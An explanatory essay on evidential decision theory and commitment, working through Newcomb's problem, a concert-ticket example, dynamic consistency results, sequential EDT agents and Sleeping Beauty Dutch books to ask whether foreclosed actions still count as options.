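# Evidential Decision Theory and Commitment: Whether Foreclosed Actions Still Count as Options

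## Evidential decision theory, policies and commitments

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is a theory of rational choice on which an agent takes the available action with the highest expected utility. She calculates each action's expected utility using her current beliefs and the supposition that she takes that action. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave the theory its standard form in 1965. Much of the writing about it concerns the debate between EDT and a rival, causal decision theory (CDT).

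A different difficulty arises when the agent has already committed to a policy that rules out some of the things she could otherwise do now. People disagree about whether EDT should still compare those actions with the ones that remain. If it should, an agent who keeps a good commitment despite new evidence in favor of breaking it violates the theory, but if it should not, she may have nothing left to decide.

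### The formula and Newcomb's problem

EDT assigns each action A a value:

V(A) = Σ P(O | A) × U(O)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes O. U(O) is the utility of an outcome, or how much the agent wants it, and P(O | A) is the probability she gives that outcome on the supposition that she does A. The letter V comes from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who used it in 1978 for what they called value, meaning how welcome it would be to learn that one was going to do A.

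Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student who thinks she has a 90% chance of passing an exam if she studies and a 20% chance if she does not. If she studies, passing has utility 1 and failing has utility −8. If she does not, the utilities are higher, 5 for passing and −2 for failing, because she has had more fun. The expected utility of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study. If she had used the same probability of passing for both actions, not studying would have had the higher expected utility, because she prefers it whether she passes or fails.

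Studying makes a pass more likely by causing it. But the formula contains nothing about causes, and an action can also raise the probability of a good outcome merely by being a sign of it. The physicist William Newcomb invented a problem that isolates this possibility, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. She knows that a predictor has already guessed her choice, and that it put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it guessed she would take only that box and left it empty otherwise.

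| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Say the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make, and that the agent's utility is just the money she receives. Then:

V(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

V(both boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

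An agent who follows EDT takes one box. It would do so even with a much less accurate predictor, because with these prizes taking one box has the higher value whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

Causal decision theory replaces P(O | A) with a probability that reflects only the action's effects, so the chance that the opaque box is full is the same for either action. Whatever that chance is, taking both boxes has an expected payoff $1,000 higher than taking only the opaque box.

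Philosophers have argued about Newcomb's problem for more than fifty years without agreeing. David Lewis charged that EDT amounts to an irrational policy of managing the news. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think that Lewis was right about EDT but that Newcomb's problem does not show it, since several other theories give the same verdict there. The question about commitments arises whether or not this dispute is settled, because someone who already accepts EDT's formula still needs to know which actions to apply it to.

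### Beliefs before and after, actions and policies

The remaining definitions use an invented example. On Monday, a concertgoer has a ticket for a Saturday show. Attending is worth $100 to her if the headline singer performs and $20 if a substitute does, and she thinks there is a 90% chance that the singer will perform. On Friday, the venue will announce who is performing. A friend who only cares about the support band will buy the ticket from her that day for $60, whatever the venue announces.

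When the announcement comes, she updates, meaning she revises her probabilities to reflect what she has learned. If the singer has cancelled, her probability that the singer will perform drops from 0.9 to roughly zero. Friday is also a decision point, a moment when she chooses among two or more available actions, here keeping or selling the ticket.

A policy assigns an action to each observation she might make. With two possible announcements and two actions she has four policies to consider, and on Monday she can value all of them:

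| Policy | Value by Monday's beliefs |
|---|---|
| Keep the ticket whatever the news | 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = $92 |
| Sell it whatever the news | $60 |
| Keep it if the singer performs, sell it if not | 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 60 = $96 |
| Sell it if the singer performs, keep it if not | 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 20 = $56 |

These are ex ante values, based on her beliefs before the relevant observation. She computes ex interim values when she acts, after updating. Once she hears of a cancellation, the ex interim value is $20 for keeping the ticket and $60 for selling it.

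DiGiovanni (2024) uses this contrast in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* to define two versions of the theory. An updateful EDT agent takes the available action that is best ex interim. An updateless EDT agent finds the policy that is best ex ante and takes the available action it prescribes. The updateless agent still uses what she observes, because she needs it to know which part of the policy applies. In the ticket case, both agents sell if the singer cancels, but in some other cases they choose differently.

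The definitions differ both in what the agent evaluates (actions or policies) and in the beliefs she uses. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, separated these differences in the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (2021), a conversation with researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He took updatelessness proper to be a matter of the beliefs, since an updateless agent evaluates her alternatives relative to some prior, whereas an updateful agent uses all her information. The choice of prior determines how much of what she knows the agent sets aside, and Abram Demski, one of the researchers, called this choice a basic problem for such theories. For the concertgoer, Monday's beliefs are the natural starting point, but Demski doubted that realistic agents have a prior at all, rather than a series of half-coherent states of belief. The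 reasons for wanting updatelessness despite these problems come mostly from cases like counterfactual mugging, in which an agent's payoff depends on what she would have done had a coin landed the other way.

Both of DiGiovanni's definitions contain the word "available", so an updateless agent needs an account of availability as much as an updateful one does.

### The list of actions

The formula for V(A) scores one action at a time, so it yields a recommendation only once we specify which actions to score. Schwarz (2020) points out in *Objects of Choice* that even someone who knew all of a rational agent's probabilities and utilities could not predict her choice without also knowing the alternatives she is meant to compare. Philosophers have rival theories of what makes an action an option, but textbook problems rarely need them because the options are listed in the problem. In Newcomb's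 problem, for example, the options are to take one box or both.

A commitment, an earlier act that fixes later behaviour, disturbs this arrangement. Suppose that on Monday the venue offers the concertgoer $15 to sign away her right to sell. Once she signs, the venue registers the ticket in her name, blocks any transfer, and admits nobody else on it. If she declines, she can follow the best of the four policies, worth $96. If she signs, she will keep the ticket whatever happens, which is worth $92, and the $15 brings her total to $107, so an agent who follows EDT signs.

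On Friday the venue announces that the singer has cancelled. The ticket holder keeps her ticket, which is now worth $20 to her, although her friend would have paid $60 for it. She has the $15 either way, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Has she violated EDT?

On the restricted reading, EDT compares only the actions that a commitment has left open. On Friday, her only open action is keeping the ticket, so EDT ranks it best. She no longer has a decision to make about selling. She made that decision correctly on Monday and has done nothing wrong since.

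On the unrestricted reading, EDT compares every action that would have been open without the commitment. Friday's list therefore includes both selling, worth $60, and keeping, worth $20, so she has fallen $40 short of the maximum. The two readings use the same formula, beliefs and utilities, and differ only over whether selling belongs on the list.

DiGiovanni argues for the restricted reading, on which an agent deliberates only between actions that are actually available. At an early stage, these may include committing to a policy, which makes later actions unavailable. His essay gives the most exact statement of the unrestricted reading, but only as an assumption he attributes to an objection. The objection is that someone who commits to act as though she had not updated is not really using her updated beliefs, so it is unclear in what sense she endorses them. DiGiovanni thinks this objection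 works only if, at every moment, an EDT agent must maximise expected utility over all the actions she would have had without any commitment. He sees no reason to accept that premise. Jesse Clifton, who helped him formulate the objection, does not endorse it either.

It is still fair to worry that a person who bound herself before every piece of news could claim to follow any method of updating, since her actions would never test it. DiGiovanni answers that she uses her beliefs whenever she has a decision to make. The concertgoer's Friday beliefs, for example, still guide everything the form left open, such as how early she arrives for the show. That seems right, though it concedes that her behaviour can differ from what her beliefs would recommend wherever she has committed herself in advance.

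A common view about utility maximisation in general also favours the restricted reading. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, many theorists apply the principle only to options under the agent's direct control, those she can adopt immediately and at will. Nobody can carry out a sequence of choices at will, so they do not apply the principle to sequences, and instead call a sequence rational if each choice in it is rational. Signing the form on Monday is under the concertgoer's direct control. Selling the ticket on Friday is not, so on this view she does not violate the principle by failing to do it.

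The unrestricted reading also has the awkward consequence that the theory would recommend signing on Monday and then count the concertgoer as irrational on Friday for what her signature guaranteed. Some defenders of CDT accept something similar about Newcomb's problem. They hold that a rational person who expected to meet the predictor would cultivate a disposition to take one box, even though taking one box would be irrational when the time came. The parallel is incomplete because the concertgoer cannot sell, whereas the person with the disposition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this position, is still free to take both boxes. The charge of irrationality in Newcomb's problem therefore rests on an alternative that the person really has.

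### Locks, penalties and resolutions

Much therefore depends on what a commitment does to the action it is meant to prevent, and people use "commitment" to mean at least three different things.

The venue's form is a lock because it makes the sale impossible, whatever the concertgoer wants on Friday. Locks are the cases where the two readings give different verdicts.

A penalty leaves the action available but makes its outcome worse. Suppose the venue had paid the same $15 but, instead of blocking transfers, charged a $50 fee for each one. Selling on Friday would then bring her $10, against $20 for keeping the ticket, so she would keep it. With a $30 fee, selling would bring $30, and an agent who follows EDT would sell and pay the fee. The two readings agree in both cases, because selling is still an option and the fee is part of its outcome. Judged on Monday, the form with the $30 fee is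 worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 30 + 15 = $108, a dollar more than the lock, because she can still sell in the one situation where she wants to.

Many arrangements that people describe as giving up an option are penalties in this sense. A person who signs an ordinary contract not to sell something can usually still sell it and pay damages. If she keeps to the contract to avoid paying damages, she has compared selling with not selling and chosen the better action, so the restricted reading isn't needed to explain her choice.

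A resolution is a decision made now about what to do later, with no outside mechanism to enforce it. Suppose the venue had paid the concertgoer $15 just for her word that she wouldn't sell her ticket, and she had sincerely resolved not to. On Friday, nothing prevents her from selling or penalises her for it. If keeping her word has no value for her in itself, selling is worth $60 and keeping the ticket $20, so if she keeps it she fails to maximise even on the restricted reading, provided that selling is still available. People do say in such cases that they "can't" go back on their decision. Schwarz gives the example of an invitation one can't accept because of a conflicting commitment, and sets this sense of "can't" aside as irrelevant to decision theory.

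Elias Schmied expects more from resolutions. In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026), Schmied suggests treating updatelessness, which has many supporters on the online forum LessWrong, as a matter of commitment rather than rational choice. The agent makes one general resolution to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Schmied thinks this can change a person's later behavior, much as deciding in the evening to get up early can get someone out of bed, but considers it an empirical question how well the resolution would hold when the stakes are life and death.

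Even so, it is not obvious which kind of commitment the resolve would be. Schmied imagines someone who faces two boxes, one containing a bomb, and has resolved in this way to take the one with the bomb. The person reaches for the harmless box, finds it impossible to take, and then reflects that taking it would bring self-hatred. If the person truly cannot take the harmless box, the resolve acts as an internal lock. But self-hatred is a penalty, which leaves the harmless box available. Self-modification, where an agent alters her own dispositions in advance, is ambiguous in the same way, because it may make an action impossible or only unpleasant.

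The remaining case is the person who could sell the ticket, would not mind having sold it, and keeps it only because she decided to on Monday. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* examines arguments that a rational agent can, roughly like this person, stick to a plan that conflicts with her present preferences. Some of these arguments appeal to the rationality of not reconsidering, and others to the benefits of a deliberative procedure that allows such choices. An updateful EDT agent cannot accept the conclusion of either kind of argument, because selling is one of her options and has the higher value.

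## When the best plan and the best later choice come apart

Without the venue's $15, the concertgoer would have had no reason to sign away her right to sell, because on Friday she would have followed her best policy without being bound to it.

Suppose a commitment costs nothing, pays nothing, and locks in whichever policy is best ex ante. On the restricted reading, keeping it is never a mistake. On the unrestricted reading, keeping it is a mistake only if some foreclosed action has a higher ex interim value than the one the policy prescribes. So the two readings can differ about such a commitment only when the best policy prescribes something other than the best later action. A payment can make them differ in almost any problem, as the venue's did, but it is easy to explain why an agent would accept $15 for an option worth $4. The hard cases are those in which she would bind herself for free,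 or even pay to be bound.

### Three conditions for agreement

Write π(o) for the action that a policy π prescribes after the observation o. The ex ante value of the policy is then:

W(π) = Σ P(o | π) × E[u | o, π]

The sum runs over the possible observations, one of which may be that nothing happens. P(o | π) is the probability that the agent observes o given that she has policy π, and E[u | o, π] is her expected utility given both o and π. An updateful agent waits until she has observed o and then takes the action a with the highest E[u | o, a], without ever calculating W.

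She will nevertheless end up following a best policy if three conditions hold:

- Fixed odds: the chance of each observation is the same whatever her policy, so P(o | π) = P(o).
- Separate branches: her prospects after o depend only on what she does at o, and not on what she would have done after some other observation, so E[u | o, π] = E[u | o, π(o)].
- No repeats: no possible world contains the same observation more than once.

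Without repeats, "what she does at o" picks out a single act, and the probabilities she arrives at by updating on o are the same ones that appear in the sum. Fixed odds and separate branches then simplify the sum to:

W(π) = Σ P(o) × E[u | o, π(o)]

Each term now depends on only one of the policy's instructions, and its weight is one the policy cannot change. The agent can therefore maximize the sum by choosing, for each observation o, the action a with the highest E[u | o, a]. An updateful agent makes the same choice when she observes o.

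The ticket case meets all three conditions. If the singer performs, keeping the ticket contributes 0.9 × 100 = $90 to the sum and selling it contributes 0.9 × 60 = $54. If the singer cancels, keeping it contributes 0.1 × 20 = $2 and selling it contributes 0.1 × 60 = $6. Adding the larger figure for each outcome gives 90 + 6 = $96, the value of the best of the four policies.

A policy can be best because it makes a bad observation less likely, but that advantage is gone once the observation has been made. This happens in XOR blackmail, where the observation is a threatening letter from a predictor. The best policy can also include an action that is a pure loss after one observation because of what the agent receives after another, as in counterfactual mugging. Finally, an observation can repeat. Sleeping Beauty may wake twice with the same evidence, so one instruction governs several acts,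 and an agent who evaluates each act by itself may count the payoffs differently from how the policy's ex ante value counts them.

Changing the odds is enough to create a conflict in the ticket case. Suppose that fans in the concertgoer's town think alike, so that her policy is evidence of theirs, and that the singer knows these audiences well. The singer cancels 10% of the time in towns where fans would keep their tickets regardless, and 40% of the time in towns where they would sell after a cancellation. Always keeping the ticket is still worth $92, but selling only after a cancellation is now worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 60 = $84. Yet if the singer cancels, the concertgoer still gets $60 by selling and $20 by keeping the ticket. Suppose the venue offered all the fans a free form that would prevent them from selling their tickets. If she expected the others to sign if she did, then under EDT,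 she should sign it. After a cancellation, the two readings would lead to different verdicts on Friday about this commitment, even though nobody had paid her to make it.

The conditions are sufficient for agreement but not necessary. If the selling towns had faced a 15% chance of cancellation instead of 40%, following the news would have been worth $94, and the best policy would still have been the one she would carry out unaided. In this example, the conflict arises only when that chance exceeds 20%.

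### Changes of plan in Jeffrey's theory

Decision theorists study this gap through dynamic consistency, the requirement that later choices agree with the plan judged best at the start. In *Bradley Conditionals and Dynamic Choice*, Huttegger and Rothfus (2021) state it for decision trees, which diagram the points at which an agent chooses or learns something. If a plan is acceptable at one point and can lead to a later one, the rest of the plan must be acceptable at the later point. They do not require the converse, so an agent may later accept a plan she first rejected. This is partly to allow for people who cannot compare some of their options.

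Huttegger and Rothfus argue for the requirement with the example of an agent who prefers plan A to plan B but foresees that she will change her mind before completing either. She may pay a fee to commit herself to A, which leaves her worse off than she would have been with stable preferences. They acknowledge that some philosophers, including Brian Hedden, deny that this sort of loss is a sign of irrationality.

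Arif Ahmed argued that causal decision theory is dynamically inconsistent and that this is a reason to prefer EDT. Gerard Rothfus replied in "Dynamic consistency in the logic of decision" (2020) that Jeffrey's version of EDT is dynamically consistent in some problems but not in others. According to the paper's abstract on PhilPeople, Rothfus establishes that EDT is dynamically consistent "within a restricted class of problems".

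According to a lemma from that paper, which Huttegger and Rothfus restate, an agent's ranking of her plans never changes merely because she has carried out a step in them. Suppose two plans begin with the same action. Their values already assume that she performs it, so when she does and updates, both values change by the same amount and their order stays the same. Only outside information can reverse the ranking, so Jeffrey's theory is dynamically consistent in problems where the agent learns nothing between her choices except what she has done.

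Information from outside raises a difficulty about what a plan is. Jeffrey's theory assigns values to propositions, so someone who wants to apply it to "keep the ticket if the singer performs, sell it if not" must first turn those words into a proposition. The simplest way is to read each "if" as a material conditional, which is true whenever its first part is false or its second part is true. The plan then amounts to a disjunction: either the singer performs and she keeps the ticket, or the singer cancels and she sells it. Jeffrey values a disjunction of two incompatible propositions as a weighted average:

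V(X or Y) = P(X | X or Y) × V(X) + P(Y | X or Y) × V(Y)

Rothfus showed that on this reading EDT is not dynamically consistent. The trouble lies in the weights, which depend on how likely the agent thinks she is to act in each of these ways. Return to the original ticket case, in which nobody predicts anything and the chance of cancellation is 10%. Suppose the concertgoer is practically certain to keep her ticket if the singer performs, and thinks there is a 10% chance that she would keep it after a cancellation. Her probabilities on Monday are then 0.90 for a performance and a kept ticket, 0.09 for a cancellation and a sale, and 0.01 for a cancellation and a kept ticket. The two leading plans come out as follows:

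V(always keep) = (0.90 × 100 + 0.01 × 20) / 0.91 ≈ $99.1

V(follow the news) = (0.90 × 100 + 0.09 × 60) / 0.99 ≈ $96.4

On Monday, the plan of always keeping the ticket ranks first, but on Friday, if the singer cancels, selling ranks first. The ticket holder seldom keeps a ticket after a cancellation, so the news that she did what the plan of always keeping requires is strong evidence that the singer did not cancel. The probability of a cancellation announcement therefore varies with the plan, although nothing in the world connects the two.

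The $99.1 is a poor guide to whether she should sign the venue's form. In this version of the case, signing is no evidence about the singer, so the chance of a cancellation given that she signs is still 10%. Always keeping the ticket is then worth $92, less than the $96 she can expect if she declines. When she is deciding whether to commit, the probabilities in W(π) ought to be conditional on the act of committing, which may be quite different evidence from her behaviour happening to fit the policy.

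Huttegger and Rothfus repair the theory by reading plans as indicative conditionals, which concern what to do if something turns out in fact to be the case. In their example, an applicant with very low self-esteem is sure a prestigious law firm will not offer her a job. If she learned that it had, she would conclude that the job was less prestigious than she had thought. She should therefore plan to decline if she gets an offer, even though she would like to accept in the counterfactual situation where a firm as good as she now imagines made her an offer.

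They borrow two properties of such conditionals from the philosopher Richard Bradley. Under Additivity, the value of a plan is the sum of the values of its conditionals, one for each observation. Under the Indicative Property, "if o, do a" ranks above "if o, do b" exactly when "o and a" ranks above "o and b". Together, these properties guarantee dynamic consistency in every decision tree. By Additivity, the best plan must contain the best conditional for each observation, since otherwise the agent could improve the plan by substituting a better one. By the Indicative Property, the action in each of these conditionals is also the one she prefers after making that observation.

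This proves that EDT can be consistent, but the result depends heavily on assumptions that separate the observations from one another, as fixed odds and separate branches do in the derivation of W. An agent who accepts both properties cannot favour a plan because what it tells her to do after one observation improves her prospects after another. Anyone who thinks that the best plan in counterfactual mugging is to pay must therefore reject at least one of the properties.

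In the dissertation summary in his *Academic CV*, Rothfus calls causal decision theory's prescriptions superior to EDT's wherever the two theories disagree about Newcomb problems. He proposes to remove the disagreement with a principle of Autonomy, under which a rational agent treats her acts as evidence only for what she believes they cause. He argues that if she satisfies this principle, causal decision theory is also dynamically consistent.

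Without some such principle, causal decision theory can fail even where EDT is safe. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz describes an agent facing a version of Newcomb's problem. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor foresaw one-boxing. The agent may also let a coin decide, and the predictor cannot foresee how it lands. Before seeing the contents, she must bet on whether the prediction was right. On one attractive form of causal decision theory, if she can choose a whole plan at once, the only plan she can rationally choose is to toss the coin and bet against the predictor, with an expected payoff of $75. If she makes the choices one at a time, she can take one box and bet on the predictor, for $125. Schwarz concludes that an agent with the power to bind her later choices should not use it. The advice fits this problem because control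 over the whole plan is a sign that the box is less likely to be full.

### Conditioning on the next action or on the whole policy

A version of EDT for sequences of choices must also specify how much of her own future behaviour an agent should treat as evidence. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) find two natural answers in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*. Their agent alternates between acting and receiving a percept, an observation that carries some utility. A hidden state of the world, such as a prediction or an illness, may influence both her percepts and her actions.

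Let h be everything that has happened so far, a the next action, e the percept that follows it, and μ the agent's probabilities. The action-evidential value of a policy is:

V(h, a) = Σ μ(e | h, a) × [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]

The sum runs over the percepts, and V(h, a, e) is the value of continuing with the policy from there. It is zero once the agent has no more steps to take. The policy-evidential value has the same form, with the rest of the policy added to what she takes as given:

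V(h, a) = Σ μ(e | h, a, rest of π) × [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]

An action-evidential agent considers what her next action indicates about the hidden state, while a policy-evidential agent considers what it would indicate if she were the kind of agent who follows the whole policy, including its instructions for situations that may never arise. The two approaches coincide when only one decision remains. Causal decision theory has only one sequential form because an agent who follows it does not treat her choices as evidence about the hidden state.

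Both of these agents are updateful, although policy-evidential EDT looks like updateless EDT. Each starts from the history so far and may adopt only a time-consistent policy, one that prescribes the highest-valued action at every later point. In *Dynamic Decision Theory*, Steele calls this approach sophisticated and describes it as orthodox, in contrast with a resolute approach that gives weight to the past as well as the future.

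Everitt and colleagues programmed the two evidential agents and a causal one and ran them on extended versions of two familiar problems. The agents made these choices:

| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb with precommitment | Refuse the contract, take one box | Refuse the contract, take one box | Sign the contract, take one box |
| Newcomb with looking | Don't look, take one box | Don't look, take one box | Indifferent about looking, take both boxes |
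| Sequential toxoplasmosis | See the doctor, don't pet the kitten | Skip the doctor, don't pet the kitten | See the doctor, pet the kitten |

In Newcomb with precommitment, the agent can pay $300,000, before the prediction, for a contract that makes her pay $2,000 if she takes both boxes. She can still take both after signing, but the penalty exceeds the $1,000 she would gain from the second box. With a predictor who errs 1% of the time, both evidential agents value refusing the contract and taking one box at $990,000, and signing and taking one box at $700,000. They refuse because they would take one box anyway. The causal agent signs because she knows that she would otherwise take both boxes.

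The toxoplasmosis problem concerns a parasite that makes people ill and also attracts them to cats. Petting a kitten is pleasant and does not cause infection, but infected people do it more often, so petting is evidence of infection. Under EDT, an agent should therefore not pet the kitten. In the sequential version, half of all agents have the parasite. Seeing a doctor cures it but lowers utility by 4 units. Among those who stay at home, healthy agents always meet a kitten and infected ones meet one 20% of the time. Infected agents pet the kitten with probability 0.8 and healthy ones with probability 0.2. Illness lowers utility by 10 units and petting raises it by 1.

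Neither evidential agent would pet the kitten, so each compares seeing the doctor, worth −4, with staying at home and not petting. The action-evidential agent thinks she has a 40% chance of falling ill without meeting a kitten if she stays at home. If she meets one and leaves it alone, her chance of being infected is 1 in 21. Staying at home is therefore worth 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21) ≈ −4.3, and she goes to the doctor. The policy-evidential agent already treats the fact that she would leave a kitten alone as evidence that she isn't infected. This lowers the 40% to 10/31, or about 32%, and raises the value of staying at home to about −3.5, so she skips the doctor.

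That last figure depends on a convention. The model requires a second action from everyone who stays at home, even from someone who is already ill and has met no kitten. The action makes no difference to her, and in the model she answers "no" half the time. Conditioning on a policy of always answering "no" therefore discards half of the histories in which she is ill. Without this halving, staying at home would be worth about −5.1 and the policy-evidential agent would see the doctor too. The weights are wrong for the same reason as in the plan of always keeping the ticket, because Everitt and colleagues also treat a policy as the set of histories that fit it. Their verdict is easier to defend if a person's attitude to kittens is a settled trait that the parasite influences. Only 20% of the people who would leave a kitten alone are then infected, which makes staying at home worth −2.

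Everitt and colleagues consider a related worry, that a policy-evidential agent might try to make rain less likely by planning to do something wildly out of character if it rains. They reply that such a plan would usually not be time-consistent, because the agent would have no reason to carry it out once it rained. Requiring time-consistency also rules out always keeping the ticket, but it can rule out policies the agent has good reason to want.

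In Newcomb with looking, for example, the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. Looking and then taking one box, whatever she sees, has a policy-evidential value of $990,000, the same as taking one box without looking. But if she looks and finds the million, taking both boxes brings $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000. If she finds the box empty, taking both brings $1,000 rather than nothing. She would take both boxes in either case, so the plan to look and take one box is not time-consistent, and she avoids looking.

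Now suppose she has to look. A policy-evidential agent values always taking one box at $990,000 and always taking both at $11,000, but without a commitment she will take both, so she would pay for a lock that commits her to one box. An action-evidential agent values the same policies at $500,000 and $501,000, because the act of looking is not evidence about the prediction and she ignores what her later choice would indicate. She therefore has no reason to bind herself. However, if the predictor also foresaw whether she would accept a lock, accepting it would be evidence that the box was full. Since accepting would be her next action, she would count that evidence and accept the lock too.

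## Sleeping Beauty's two bets

The most explicit argument for the restricted reading concerns a problem in which one observation can occur twice in the same world. The standard version comes from a 2000 paper by the philosopher Adam Elga. On Sunday, researchers put a woman called Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her briefly on Monday and, only if the coin landed tails, again on Tuesday. Whenever she wakes, she has no memory of an earlier awakening and cannot tell which day it is. She knows all of this before she goes to sleep. When she wakes, what probability should she assign to the coin having landed heads?

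Halfers answer 1/2. They argue that Beauty learns nothing about the coin by waking, since she was certain to wake at least once however it landed. Thirders answer 1/3, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, a third of the awakenings would follow heads.

Thirders can derive their answer from the self-indication assumption (SIA). This is a rule for anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions about the world from facts about one's own place in it. Under SIA, a person who observes x gives each possible world w a probability proportional to:

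P(w) × n(w)

P(w) is the probability she gave world w beforehand, and n(w) is the number of observers in w who observe x. In Beauty's problem each awakening counts as one observer, so heads gets a weight of 1/2 × 1 and tails gets 1/2 × 2, which normalize to probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. Halfers can instead use a minimal rule that discards the worlds in which nobody observes x and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. Somebody wakes in both of Beauty's worlds, so heads and tails each stay at 1/2.

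If the coin landed tails, Beauty faces the same decision twice with the same information, so her choice today is nearly conclusive evidence of her choice on the other day. Under EDT, she therefore counts the bet's payoff in the tails world twice when deciding whether to accept. Under causal decision theory, she would count it once, because accepting today does not cause her to accept on the other day.

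### Briggs's bets

The philosopher R. A. Briggs used these facts in 2010 to build a trap for an EDT agent who is a thirder. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* paraphrases it as follows. The researchers offer Beauty one bet on Sunday, before she goes to sleep, and another each time she wakes. Her winnings and losses in dollars are:

| Bet | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | 15 + 2ε | −15 + ε |
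| Waking bet (each time) | −20 + ε | 5 + ε |

The letter ε stands for a small sum that makes the bets attractive rather than merely fair. On Sunday, Beauty can value all four policies, remembering that after tails she meets the waking bet twice:

| Policy | Total if heads | Total if tails | Ex ante value | Value if ε = $0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Sunday bet only | 15 + 2ε | −15 + ε | 3ε/2 | $0.15 |
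| Waking bets only | −20 + ε | 10 + 2ε | −5 + 3ε/2 | −$4.85 |
| Every bet | −5 + 3ε | −5 + 3ε | −5 + 3ε | −$4.70 |

The best policy is to take the Sunday bet and refuse the others. But when an EDT thirder wakes, she values the waking bet at:

1/3 × (−20 + ε) + 2/3 × 2 × (5 + ε) = 5ε/3

With ε at ten cents, this is about 17 cents, so accepting is better than refusing. She took the Sunday bet because it was worth 3ε/2, and now she takes the waking bet too, so she loses 5 − 3ε, or $4.70, however the coin landed. A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone would accept one by one but that together guarantee her a loss. This one is diachronic because the bets come at different times.

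Her calculation uses the number of awakenings twice. SIA doubles the odds of tails because tails contains two awakenings, and EDT then doubles the payoff for the same reason. If N is the number of awakenings in a world w and X is the payoff from one waking bet there, the ex ante value of always accepting is the sum of P(w) × N × X over the two worlds. An EDT thirder uses a multiple of the sum of P(w) × N² × X, which gives tails four times the weight of heads instead of twice.

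Either of the two doublings would be harmless without the other. Christopher Hitchcock had already published a Dutch book in 2004 that catches people who make neither. Beauty pays $15 on Sunday for a bet that returns $30 on tails, and on each awakening she pays $10 for a bet that returns $20 on heads. If she buys them all, she is $5 down in either case. A halfer who follows causal decision theory finds each of these bets exactly fair, and a tiny discount would make her buy. As Conitzer recounts in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2015), Kai Draper and Joel Pust later pointed out that a halfer who follows EDT would refuse the waking bet, because she counts the loss on tails twice. These are the values of accepting one of the waking bets for each kind of agent, with Briggs's ε again at ten cents:

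| Agent | Hitchcock's waking bet | Briggs's waking bet |
|---|---|---|
| Causal halfer | $0 | −$7.40 |
| Causal thirder | −$3.33 | −$3.23 |
| EDT halfer | −$5.00 | −$4.85 |
| EDT thirder | −$10.00 | $0.17 |

The causal thirder and the EDT halfer always agree about whether to accept, because each includes N once. Briggs proved that neither is vulnerable to a Dutch book in the original problem or in a range of variants. The choice between these two pairings is still disputed. For example, *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends the halfer position against Hitchcock's bets by arguing that causal decision theory is unsuitable for Beauty's problem.

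The EDT thirder runs into trouble even without the Sunday bet. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) describes a simpler game in which Beauty chooses Left or Right each time she wakes. Left pays 5 if the coin landed heads, and Right pays 2 if it landed tails. Always choosing Left is worth 2.5 ex ante, and always choosing Right is worth 2. An EDT thirder values Left at 1/3 × 5, or about 1.7, and Right at 2/3 × 2 × 2, or about 2.7, so she chooses Right. She cannot lose anything in this game, but she still departs from her best policy.

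### What Beauty can do on Sunday

Many people have concluded that someone who follows EDT should not update as SIA requires, or that someone who does should give up EDT. DiGiovanni thinks she can keep both. His argument distinguishes a Beauty who can commit herself on Sunday from one who cannot, and it runs roughly like this:

1. An EDT agent takes the action that is best by her current beliefs, among those available to her.
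2. Committing to a policy is itself an action, and it can make later actions unavailable.
3. If Beauty can commit on Sunday, she has not yet woken in the experiment and has nothing to update on. By Sunday's beliefs her best policy is to take only the Sunday bet, so she commits to that.
4. When she wakes, she has no decision left to make about the waking bet, and she breaks no rule of EDT by failing to accept it.
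5. If she cannot commit, she does have a decision to make when she wakes. She thinks tails likely enough to make the bet worth taking, and she should take it, whatever she did on Sunday.

A critic can fault the committed Beauty only by assuming the unrestricted reading, which DiGiovanni rejects. On that reading, her refusal falls 17 cents short.

The commitment is worth much more than 17 cents to her. On Sunday she can foresee that without it she will accept every bet and lose $4.70, while with it she can expect to gain 15 cents, so she would pay up to $4.85 to be bound. She differs from the concertgoer, who signed away her right to sell because the venue paid her.

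The argument also requires a real commitment. If the researchers let her sign a form on Sunday and will not sell waking bets to anyone who has signed, the form is a lock, and steps 3 and 4 apply to it directly. A penalty would work just as well. If she could arrange to pay a fine each time she accepted a waking bet, any fine above ε, say eleven cents, would make the bet unattractive even by her updated beliefs, so she would never pay it. The two readings would then agree, as they do with the venue's transfer fee.

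Merely resolving to decline doesn't help Beauty, because she can still accept on Monday, and accepting is better by her updated beliefs. So DiGiovanni's claim that she can commit must mean that she can change which options she will have or what penalties they will carry. Many real people in her position could do neither.

The Beauty who cannot commit loses $4.70 for certain. The restricted reading does not help her, because none of her options has been removed, so an EDT thirder should take the bet under either reading. To defend her, DiGiovanni needs the separate claim in step 5 that two decisions can together guarantee a loss without either being a mistake.

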